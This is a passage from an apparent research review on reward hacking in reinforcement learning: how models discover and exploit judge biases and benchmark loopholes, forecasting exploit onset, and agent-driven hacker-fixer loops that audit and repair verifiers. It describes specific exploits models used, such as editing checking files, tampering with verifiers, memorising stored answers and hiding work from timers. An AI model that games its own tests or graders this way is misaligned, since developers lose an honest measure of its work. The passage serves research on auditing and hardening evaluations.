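Exposure describes the model before training, so it predicts the first exploit but not what follows. In four of the runs with two planted patterns, the model produced one pattern much more often, while the judge accepted the other more readily. The common pattern rose first in all four. In three of them, the pattern that the judge favored began rising 10, 20 and 130 steps after the common one and then overtook it.

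The takeovers have the same cause as the effect of hard problems. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the judge's overall acceptance rate approaches its rate for that exploit. If that rate is 0.61, a pattern with a rate of 0.90 has a clear advantage, but it can gain only if the model still produces it. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, and it kept the exploit with the lower acceptance rate to the end. The lost pattern had started at 0.59% of responses, higher than the 0.39% in a run of the same design where it did take over, so its starting rate can't explain the loss, which may have been due to chance.

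Training let the rarer pattern disappear, as in entropy collapse, whereas a quality-diversity search would have kept an example of it. Each run by Lyu and colleagues revealed only one or two exploits, and the 24 runs on the four main judges covered only four of the 14 patterns. Watching what a model learns to exploit is therefore a poor way to list a judge's loopholes. Testing the judge on all the patterns found many more, but only ones that people had already listed.

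Models with different starting points can settle on different exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit this during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain exploits. After this, several more learned to exploit the task, although Llama 3.1 8B still did not.

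Khalifa and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the contaminated solutions tampered with the checking file in nearly every exploit, while a three-billion-parameter model without that fine-tuning always changed the puzzle. A developer who trained only one of these models would probably have missed the other's loophole. Sampling at a higher temperature would have helped very little, because even at a temperature of 1 the larger model changed the puzzle's target in only 0.04% of its exploits. The models also differed in size, so we can't attribute the difference in exploits entirely to fine-tuning, but the result is still good evidence for training from several starting points to find loopholes.

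### Discovering a bias and exploiting it

A model may find a judge's bias early but take a long time to exploit it fully. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures *discoverability*, which is how soon exploitation begins, separately from *exploitability*, which is how fast it grows afterwards.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on open-ended tasks. One judge scored the responses against a written list of criteria, or *rubric*, and a second judge added a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or praise of the response itself. Because the two scores were separate, the researchers could see when the model began to gain from the bonus instead of from better answers.

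For each feature, they also used the first 60 training steps to calculate an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a successful response contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
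| Following instructions | A fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | A friendly tone | – | Never |
| Health advice | A friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health advice | A fixed structure | – | Never |

Within each task, the model first exploited the features that went with good answers. This is probably because ordinary training makes such features more common as the answers improve, even before the bonus has much effect. An audit of the untrained model would miss this increase. But there were only six runs, and the features also differed in how common they were at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model never exploited two of the biases because it rarely produced those features.

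Once exploitation had begun, most of the features spread quickly. The exception was the fixed structure, which took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the structure correctly in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. This suggests that the model's ability to produce the structure limited its progress more than the size of the reward did. The evidence comes from a single feature, but it is a reason to retest a judge before a more capable model trains against it, since that model could easily exploit a bias that the previous one barely could.

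### Predicting when exploitation will begin

Since exploits collect rewards at different speeds, exposure also gives a rough forecast of timing. For the first exploits in their main runs, Lyu and colleagues fitted the line

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log(exposure)

where t is the step at which exploitation begins and the logarithms are natural. Doubling the exposure therefore halves the wait. In the example above, pattern A would take off at about step 90, and pattern B at about step 240 if A had not taken over first. In all nine later runs where exposure named the right pattern, exploitation began within the range that the researchers had recorded in advance. These ranges were wide, however. One ran from step 44 to step 153.

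Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to forecast the timing for a whole training *recipe*, which includes the model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits. Their coding tasks have built-in loopholes, and the simulator works as follows:

1. It estimates, from samples of the untrained model, how likely each problem is to produce a correct solution, an exploit or something else.
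2. It draws random outcomes for the problems in the next training step.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for all problems, using rules fitted to a few earlier training runs.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of training, then starts again to build up a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with four billion. The predictions were wrong by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were wrong by 23.5%, because runs of one recipe vary so much. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, perhaps because its runs never reached onset and were all assigned the final step. Leaving that recipe out raises the simulator's average error to 12.9%, still much lower than the error from five real runs.

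A higher rate of exploits before training did not always mean an earlier onset. This doesn't contradict the results on exposure, which compare patterns within one run and so under the same recipe. Changing the recipe can shift onset a great deal. Sampling more responses per problem brought it forward, probably because the model was more likely to come across a rare exploit. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Four orders that the researchers chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. A developer who wanted to find loopholes could instead choose a recipe that brings exploits out early.

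The simulator predicts when a model will exploit a known loophole, but not which of several it will exploit. It also needs earlier runs on the same problems to learn how exploits spread. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests the model directly during training and gives a shorter warning, a signal that rises about 40 steps before exploitation does.

### Small models and planted patterns

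Most of these experiments used models with at most seven or eight billion parameters and tested loopholes or habits that the researchers had planted. Lyu and colleagues warn that larger models may find patterns outside their list of 14. Researchers can't calculate the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of, so the method shares this weakness with a fixed grid of attack types.

A low exposure doesn't guarantee safety either. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but those runs lasted only 300 steps. Prime Intellect rewarded one word that appeared in 0.16% of responses before training. With 128 responses per step, that is an exposure of about 0.2. The line Lyu and colleagues fitted predicts that exploitation would start after step 1,400, but the word was in 47.7% of responses by step 100. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher and a different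 reward, so the threshold and the timing formula need recalculating for each new setup.

Models exploit judges even without planted patterns. Huang and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters that began as an ordinary base model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studied a judge's natural mistakes. With a weak judge, the rate of undeserved credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, and the pattern was the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Exploitation is therefore less likely to be peculiar to very small models, but the study didn't test whether exposure predicts which mistakes larger models will exploit.

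The research group EleutherAI studied a wider range of exploits by fine-tuning a model with 20 billion parameters on coding exploits and testing it on other kinds. At the earliest checkpoint, only two of roughly 10,000 attempts succeeded, each with a different kind of exploit. Four generally more complicated kinds did not appear until much later. Most of the early exploits also looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention exploiting or cheating, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at a later one. These results fit the idea that models begin with whatever exploits they happen to sample, though the experiment used supervised training on exploits and gave the model hints about the loopholes.

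A model that deliberately searches for loopholes may not find them in the same order, because it can reach exploits it would almost never produce by accident. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit coding tasks during reinforcement learning unless they were explicitly told to look for exploits. Auditors of training environments give their agents the same kind of instruction.

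## Agents that hunt for exploits in benchmarks: strong auditors and weaker hackers

A developer can give an agent that hunts for exploits resources that a model in training usually lacks, such as the grading code, a list of known flaws and time to test its ideas. The agent can be one of the best models available or a cheaper, weaker one that compensates with extra information and repeated attempts. The strong auditors described here broke nearly every benchmark they examined. Using weaker hackers made benchmarks harder for stronger models to exploit but left many loopholes open.

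### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

BenchJack is the system that Wang and colleagues used to find 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. They first reviewed past incidents of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

1. The agent and the verifier share an environment.
2. The agent can reach the answers.
3. The verifier runs code or commands that the agent controls.
4. The agent's output can contain instructions that sway a language-model judge.
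5. The verifier looks only for matching words.
6. The checks leave out part of the task.
7. The verifier trusts results that the agent could have altered.
8. The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

BenchJack guides a coding agent, Claude Code, through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark awards its scores. It then compares the code with the eight classes and lists the flaws it finds. Finally, it builds an exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, runs it and improves it. BenchJack can read the whole benchmark while planning, but the finished exploit may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

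These exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, where the exploit passed every task in one part.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how much damage they could do. One flaw in the shared grading code can matter more than dozens of flaws in single tasks. A search aimed only at a high score therefore needs very little variety. A developer who plans to repair the benchmark needs more variety, because fixing one flaw leaves the others in place.

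Wang and colleagues tested this by having another coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits then almost never worked. But when BenchJack searched again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. A developer who retested with only the old exploits would have wrongly concluded that nearly all the benchmarks were fixed.

On those four benchmarks, three rounds of search and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues chose the four because the first patches had worked on them, so the result may not hold for the other benchmarks. In several of the others, the agent and the verifier run in the same environment, and the researchers think only a redesign would help.

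The eight classes have the same weakness as Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid of attack types. They cover all the incidents the researchers reviewed, but the researchers derived them from those same incidents. BenchJack then used the classes to guide its search, so the audit can't show how many flaws outside them it missed.

### What an empty search proves

The zeros on WebArena and OSWorld mean only that BenchJack found no more exploits. If a searcher has a chance p of finding an exploit on each independent attempt, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest chance per attempt that is still reasonably consistent with n failures:

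p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 25,000 | 0.01% |

Three failures are thus very weak evidence, and even 1,000 do not rule out an exploit that a model in training would come across regularly. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the formula applies only to the searcher that made the attempts.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a search of this kind, done before the company trained its models by reinforcement learning. Engineers first removed material that could give away solutions, such as leftover build files and later versions of the code. They then gave a hack agent examples of exploits from early experiments and had it look for those and for new ones. It found many exploits that the models hadn't used in training and that the clean-up had missed. The engineers fixed these and kept rerunning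 the agent, which repeatedly found more weaknesses, until it found no exploit in any environment.

Exploits still appeared during training. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of the models' attempts, but each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so even 1% would be about 250 exploits per step. The low rate can't be credited to the search alone, because a grading agent also cancelled the reward for confirmed exploits. The rate also excludes any exploits the grading agent failed to recognise.

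Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience in *Avalon-M1*. They audited their environments before training a model to work in teams of up to nine agents, but still merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during training. Some fixes corrected crashes or wrong grades, not loopholes. But 60 environments had been showing the model part of the reference answer or the hidden tests, for example in error messages.

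The model in training has been called "the most thorough auditor", although at 120 billion parameters it was well short of the frontier. Its main advantage was probably the number of attempts it made. Each round of checks during training covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit, an auditor making 100 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time, while a model making 25,000 attempts would find it about 25 times. A loophole can therefore come up often in training even if an auditor would rarely find it.

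The model also found exploits that took some ingenuity. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, and the verifier tested it on altered versions of the public test programs so that memorised answers wouldn't work. One agent built a table that matched all 518 altered programs to stored answers, and scored 1,247. The best honest score was 289.

However, training doesn't produce a report of a model's exploits, so someone has to find them in the records. Zarov and colleagues searched for known signs of cheating, examined the three best sessions in each environment and looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions had the same score because a constant answer scored 75% as high as the best honest result. A rare exploit with an ordinary score would be much harder to spot.

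Repairs also pushed the model toward other exploits. On one set of software tasks, Zarov and colleagues removed the official fixes from the project history. A later audit showed that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had instead downloaded the code or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

They also found that 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks Xiaomi had released still contained the solution in another branch of the code. It isn't clear whether Xiaomi's hack agent had screened that release, so this loophole may reflect a mistake in publishing the tasks rather than a failure of the search. Either way, a search can't rule out loopholes in versions of an environment that it didn't cover. A developer could plant a few loopholes before an audit and see how many the agent finds, which would give some idea of how much to trust a search that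 finds nothing.

### How many tasks have an exploit?

The number of tasks found to be hackable in a benchmark depends on how hard someone has looked. Three papers with several authors in common give different counts for the same five collections of command-line tasks. All three describe blind attacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The latest is *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

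| Paper | Tasks examined | Tasks with an exploit | Exploitable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 14 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 |

The numbers of tasks examined differ because the collections overlap by 108 tasks, which the total of 1,968 includes twice. With the 1,860 distinct tasks as the total, the June figure would be 17%.

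The number of tasks counted as exploitable depends partly on the standard of proof. *Terminal Wrench* began with more than 40,000 attempts, which produced 395 candidate tasks, and 331 remained after further attempts and checks. Counting all the candidates would have put the share of tasks found exploitable at 21%.

The rise to 409 is harder to explain. All of the increase since June is in the Terminal Bench family, where the count went from 85 to 171. Duplicates can't explain it, because *Terminal Wrench* had only 348 exploitable tasks even with duplicates included. But Zeng and colleagues report the same 3,632 successful exploit runs as the earlier papers. They may have updated the task count but not the run count, though they don't say so. The increase is therefore poor evidence that newer attackers found more.

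Even 47 is low compared with BenchJack's near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench, which also has 89 tasks. BenchJack could read the grading code and looked for a flaw that affected every task. The three audits were blind, and *Terminal Wrench* describes its exploits as specific to individual tasks. A benchmark can therefore look mostly sound in a blind audit and still have one loophole that compromises every task.

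*Terminal Wrench* also reports 1,495 successful exploit runs for Gemini, 1,119 for Claude and 1,018 for GPT-5.4. These totals don't show whether the models exploited the same tasks or used the same loopholes. Three models that each exploit 200 tasks could cover anywhere from 200 to 600 tasks between them. The totals also partly reflect how willing each model was to exploit tasks. Although the instructions called for shortcuts, Claude solved the task honestly in 1,027 runs and Gemini in only 38.

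### The hacker-fixer loop

An audit is most useful if someone then repairs the loopholes. Zhong and colleagues automated both steps with three agents, a *hacker*, a *fixer* and a *solver*:

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. The loop leaves out tasks that it can't solve.
2. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts per round and sees summaries of its failures.
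3. The fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier to reject it.
4. The solver attempts the task under the changed verifier. If it passes, the change stays. Otherwise the loop discards the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The loop returns to the second step. It ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds.

Without the solver, the fixer could stop every exploit by making a verifier that rejects everything.

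Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, was both the hacker and the fixer. To compensate, the hacker could read the verifier's source code for the first eight rounds, and fixers working on different tasks could share general repairs through a common pool. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models that couldn't see the source code.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
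|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task because all the KernelBench tasks used share the same verifier. Each model made 49 attempts, so the zeros are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also collected the attacks once and rescored them against each new verifier. This is reasonable for attackers that get no feedback, but it doesn't test attackers that can learn from failure.

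The KernelBench loop also produced a verifier that rejected every legitimate solution. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution as the solver instead of a model. That solution didn't submit its code in the usual way, so it still passed after the fixer blocked the usual way. Another repair, made after the loop ended, restored the pass rate for legitimate attempts to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attack rates stayed at zero.

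On Terminal Bench, where a model was the solver, the pass rate for legitimate attempts fell from 76% to 65%. Part of the drop in successful attacks may therefore come from verifiers that are harder to satisfy, even for legitimate attempts.

The loop gave less protection against exploits that people had devised. The researchers described eight of these to Gemini 3.1 Pro, one at a time, and its success on Terminal Bench fell only from 50% to 39%. They suggest that some human exploits require creative leaps that agents don't yet make. If so, developers have good reason to use human testers as well as models. However, the descriptions also gave the attacker extra information, which makes these exploits harder to stop.

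### Source access and shared repairs

Zhong and colleagues also ran the KernelBench loop without source access, without shared repairs, and with both removed. The table gives success rates on the tested task. In the columns marked "known exploits", the attacker had a description of an exploit from public reports.

| Hacker in the loop | Shared repairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Opus 4.7, known exploits | Opus 4.7, no hints |
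|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | – | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind | No | 52% | 20% | 44% | 61% |
| Blind | Yes | 6% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Reads the source | No | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads the source | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Source access and sharing were each nearly enough alone. Source access helped a single hacker find more kinds of exploit in the verifier, while sharing added the findings of hackers working on up to 100 tasks. In the full version, the final verifier for the tested task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the tested task itself.

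The result for blind hackers with shared repairs gives some support to using many weak searchers. The same model, without any new information, gave much better protection once it had worked on many tasks. But it also made many more attempts, so the experiment can't separate the value of different starting points from the value of a larger search.

Models from the same family may share a blind spot. In the run where the blind hacker had no shared repairs, its own repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted success from 76% to 20% but had no effect on Opus 4.7. Gemini 3 Flash may have found the exploits that Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to use and missed those that Opus tends to use. This is only weak evidence for using hackers from several model families, because it comes from one task and one run.

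On Terminal Bench, source access and shared repairs had different effects. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 42% of the time on the original tasks, 24% after a loop with source access alone, 22% after one with shared repairs alone and 17% after one with both. (The original rate is slightly higher than in the earlier table because it combines several runs.) With descriptions of the human exploits, its original rate was 52%, and the corresponding rates were 46%, 56% and 40%. Sharing repairs between blind hackers gave no protection against the human exploits, probably because none of them had tried anything similar and so they had no relevant repairs to share.

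### Moving the verifier out of reach

Zeng and colleagues made three main changes to the loop. Before any search, they moved the verifier into a separate environment and copied in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The hacker could read the source code in every round, for up to 15 rounds. Each repair also had to pass three checks: a review of whether it changed the task, a replay of known legitimate solutions, and a new attempt by a solver.

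GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on Terminal Bench and on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra ran it on KernelBench. The researchers then tested the verifiers against three stronger models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loop cost only an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task.

The table gives Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task under each condition. The hints describe known kinds of exploit.

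| Version of the tasks | Attacks, no hints | Attacks with hints | Attacks with source access | Legitimate attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate verifier only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Loop, after 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop, after 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Loop, after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
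| Loop with a blind hacker, after 15 rounds | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |

Unhinted attacks fell by 58 percentage points, and separating the verifier from the agent accounts for about 40 of those points. This result fits BenchJack's finding that patches work best on benchmarks that already keep the two apart. The separation requires no search for exploits, so a developer should probably make this change before running any hacker.

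After separation, Opus 5 did worse with hints than without them. Most of the hints described ways to tamper with the verifier's environment, which the agent could no longer reach, so it may have used its attempts on ideas that no longer worked. A list of known exploits can therefore narrow a search unhelpfully once designers have blocked them.

Separation did much less to stop attackers that could read the verifier. After 15 rounds of repairs, Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts with source access, and at least once on 72% of the tasks. Its final success rate on KernelBench was 81.1% with source access, although it never succeeded there without it. The earlier KernelBench zeros also came from attackers without source access, so they aren't evidence that few loopholes remained. If a benchmark's grading code is public, the rates with source access may be more relevant.

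Luna could both solve and exploit all 102 tasks, so these rates don't describe Terminal Bench as a whole. Before the repairs, Opus 5 exploited 295 tasks across all three benchmarks without hints. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts to exploit 201 of them, but three failures are weak evidence that a task is safe.

### One repair or repeated repairs

A developer could save effort by collecting many exploits first and repairing them all at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the same tasks. Luna had up to 45 attempts against each separated verifier, and the fixer then made one repair based on up to 15 successful exploits. One version required the repair to pass the usual checks, and the other did not.

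| Method | Attacks, no hints | Attacks with source access | Legitimate attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated search and repair, 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated search gave better protection, but the full loop cost about six times as much ($153 against $25 in total). The comparison is fairer after two rounds, when the hacker had made at most six attempts per task. Attack rates were by then 18.3% without hints and 76.8% with source access, both already lower than after one repair with checks. The number of attacks therefore can't explain the difference, though the loop may still have spent more on repairs and checks.

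Searching again after each repair probably works better because the hacker then has to find a different loophole, as Krcah's jumping creatures did. Against an unchanged verifier, 15 successful exploits could all use the same one.

For example, in a task from Astropy, an astronomy software library, the hacker first replaced the tests with its own. After the fixer protected the tests, the hacker disabled a function they used to compare results, and then attacked the function that replaced it. It later made up answers, skipped tests and ended the run early, and each attack led to another repair. The version repaired only once also protected the tests but left the comparison function open to attack. With source access, Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired version in none.

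Repeated repair without the checks reduced attacks with source access further, to 57.5%, but it also damaged the benchmark, as the share of legitimate attempts that passed dropped to 71.2%. Most of this damage had occurred by the second round.

The gains from repetition also shrank. Unhinted attacks hardly fell after the fifth round, while attacks with source access were still falling at the fifteenth. A developer who measured only unhinted attacks might have stopped early and missed the later improvements.

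### Information, repetition and model strength

The clearest example of how information helps hackers is a KernelBench exploit that slows down the reference program. Hackers with source access found it twice, while 49 blind attempts missed it. The exploit produced a reported speedup of nearly 94,000 times.

However, this case doesn't isolate the effect of information. The successful hackers worked inside the loop, where earlier repairs may have closed easier exploits and pushed the hackers toward unusual ones. Zhong and colleagues also don't say how many attempts these hackers made, so we can't compare the two success rates.

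The version of the October loop with a blind hacker gives better evidence, because it used the same model and the same limit on rounds. It reduced Opus 5's unhinted success by only four percentage points beyond what separation had achieved, compared with 18 points when the hacker could read the source. More rounds did not help the blind hacker either, as Opus 5's success rate was 24.2% after five rounds and 25.8% after 15. Repetition seems to be useful only while the hacker can still find exploits for the fixer to repair.

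Part of the benefit of source access may come from a longer search. The blind version cost about $56, against $153 for the full loop, probably because the blind hacker more often failed three times, which ended the loop. The effects of source access and search length are hard to separate, since a hacker that understands the verifier also has more to try.

Source access can therefore replace some capability. A weak model that can read the verifier finds loopholes that a stronger model without that access would otherwise exploit, and some that the stronger model would probably miss. This doesn't show that weak models are better auditors, because neither paper tested a strong model with source access as the hacker, which would be the natural comparison for a developer who can afford one.

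The available evidence suggests that a stronger hacker would find more exploits. Luna and Opus 5 could both read the Terminal Bench verifiers, but Opus 5 still exploited most of the tasks after Luna's 15 rounds. Luna might have found some of the remaining loopholes with more attempts, since the attack rate was still falling. In one KernelBench task, though, the loop ended when Terra failed three times in a row after five repairs. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor that the timer didn't measure.

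These experiments also can't show whether the weaker hackers found anything Opus 5 would have missed with the same access. Zeng and colleagues measured how often the stronger models succeeded before and after the repairs, not which loopholes each model found. A repair could lower Opus 5's success rate by closing a loophole it would have found anyway. To measure what the weaker model adds, an experimenter would have to give both models the source code and the same budget, then compare their exploits one by one.

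## Several cheap models against one better model in finding software flaws

A publicly disclosed software vulnerability usually has a CVE number, which identifies one particular fault in the code and makes it easier to compare searchers flaw by flaw. An experimenter can give several models the vulnerable version of a program, record which numbered flaws each model finds, and count how many they share. With jailbreaks or benchmark exploits, the measured overlap depends much more on how the experimenter groups the findings.

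### A test with 95 known flaws

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, built a test of this kind from 95 vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, and AISLE's own system had originally found all 95 flaws. The test works as follows:

1. The scanner receives the vulnerable version of a project and the names of one to seven files to examine, but no description of the flaw or its fix.
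2. A model reads the files and reports up to five suspected vulnerabilities.
3. Three rounds of review and a final decision filter out weak reports.
4. A judge, the larger model GPT-5.6 Terra, compares the remaining reports with the known flaw. A report earns credit only if it has the right code path, cause, attack conditions and consequences.

The ten models tested were all cheap, costing $0.03 to $1.50 per million input tokens. Each model made four passes over all 95 flaws with a short briefing about the surrounding code and four without it.

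| Search | Distinct flaws found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the best single model, four passes | 65 | $128 |
| The four best models, one pass each | 68 on average | – |
| Three cheap models, 12 passes in total | 70 | $66 |
| All ten models, four passes each | 84 | – |

The second row is the clearest evidence for variety because it uses the same number of passes as the first. Replacing three of Luna's passes with one from each of the other three models raised the total by three flaws, even though those models were weaker than Luna. Given the briefing and four passes each, they found 62, 58 and 56 flaws.

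Each model also found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. On average, a single pass found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. A developer who ran each model once would therefore mistake some flaws it missed by chance for flaws it was unable to find.

The third row is closer to the choice facing a developer with a fixed budget. Luna cost about $32 per pass, so $66 would have paid for only two passes. At equal cost, the three cheap models' lead over Luna would probably be larger than the five flaws in the table. But these figures exclude the time people spend checking reports. With the briefing, each model produced an average of 4.1 distinct reports for every known flaw it found, and using more models produces more reports to check.

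These margins are small, and Simecek and colleagues describe the comparison of one pass from each of four models as exploratory. They picked the four best models using the same 95 flaws they then used to score the combination. Ten models can form 120 groups of three, so choosing a group after seeing the results could easily raise its score by a few flaws. A fairer test would choose the group on one set of flaws and score it on another.

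In an earlier AISLE study that supports the same conclusion, Simecek and colleagues report that reaching a fixed level of reliability cost about $41 by running the strongest model repeatedly and under $1 with a mixture of cheap models. The study covered different flaws, but it came from the same company, which has a commercial interest in showing that a well-designed system matters more than an expensive model. AISLE has released the data and raw records of HoF-Bench, so others can check the HoF-Bench result.

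The search included no frontier model. Luna is itself a small model, so the result shows that a mixture of cheap models can beat the best cheap model, but not whether it can beat the best model available. The models were also given the relevant files, which removed much of the work of deciding where to look. A stronger model might have a bigger advantage when searching a whole project.

### Flaws that every model missed

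With the briefing, all ten models found 21 of the flaws and all ten missed 11. If the models had succeeded independently, their individual success rates would imply about 0.2 flaws found by all ten and about 0.03 missed by all ten. Evidently, the same flaws tended to be easy or hard for every model.

| Language | Flaws | Best single model | All ten models | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
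| PHP | 26 | 19 | 24 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 28 | 36 | 9 |

Combining models added nothing on JavaScript, where one model found every flaw. It added the most on C, but C also accounted for nine of the 11 flaws that no model found. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the C flaws depend on conditions that build up over many function calls, so the evidence often lies outside the files the model reads. If so, the models all lack the same information, and adding more models that read the same files wouldn't help. The effect of the briefing fits this explanation. It raised the ten models' total successes only from 493 to 514, but cut the number of flaws they all missed from 16 to 11.

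The benchmark probably understates how much language models' blind spots overlap, because it includes only flaws that AISLE's system, which also uses language models, had already found. It therefore omits any flaws that no such system can find.

Still, the models didn't simply find the same flaws in order of difficulty. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the chance that scanner i finds flaw j in one pass is

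logit(p_ij) = α + θ_i − δ_j

where θ_i is the scanner's overall strength, δ_j is the flaw's difficulty and α is a constant. The fit was much better when they let the chance for each combination of scanner and flaw vary around this prediction. Repeated passes by one model thus agreed with each other more than its overall strength and the flaw's difficulty would predict. One likely reason is that models have particular strengths and weaknesses, which would also explain why a pass by a different model added more than another pass by the same one.

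### Twenty-four configurations on one program

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) did include frontier models. The researchers used one scanning system on about 150 files of a real program that passes requests to language models. The program's vulnerabilities weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised published descriptions of them. The study tested 24 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it as an agent (its *harness*), and ran each one twice.

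They then merged reports with the same root cause. A model from a different family reviewed each new finding, and a finding counted only if a working demonstration confirmed it. This left 265 security flaws. The best configuration, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%), and 38 flaws turned up in only one configuration. The table shows some of the configurations, with combined totals calculated from the overlap between each configuration's two runs.

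| Model | First run | Second run | Distinct flaws over both | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 160 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 130 | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 108 | 84 | 130 | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 | 110 | 129 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 111 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 105 | $1.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 23 | 23 | $0.01 |

Price was a poor guide to the number of flaws found. Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash each found more than either GPT-5.5 or Opus 5, at no more than about a tenth of the cost per finding. However, the models ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the differences. The costs also mix actual charges with estimates.

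The comparison between 160 and 265 exaggerates the value of variety, because the larger figure comes from 48 runs and the smaller from two. GLM-5.3's second run added 33 flaws to its first, and a third would probably have added more. A rough capture–recapture estimate of how many flaws GLM-5.3 could eventually reach multiplies the two runs' totals and divides by their overlap:

127 × 115 / 82 ≈ 178

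This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all flaws within reach are equally easy to find. But it leaves a gap of 87 flaws, so it seems likely that some of the other configurations' findings really were hard for GLM-5.3 to reach.

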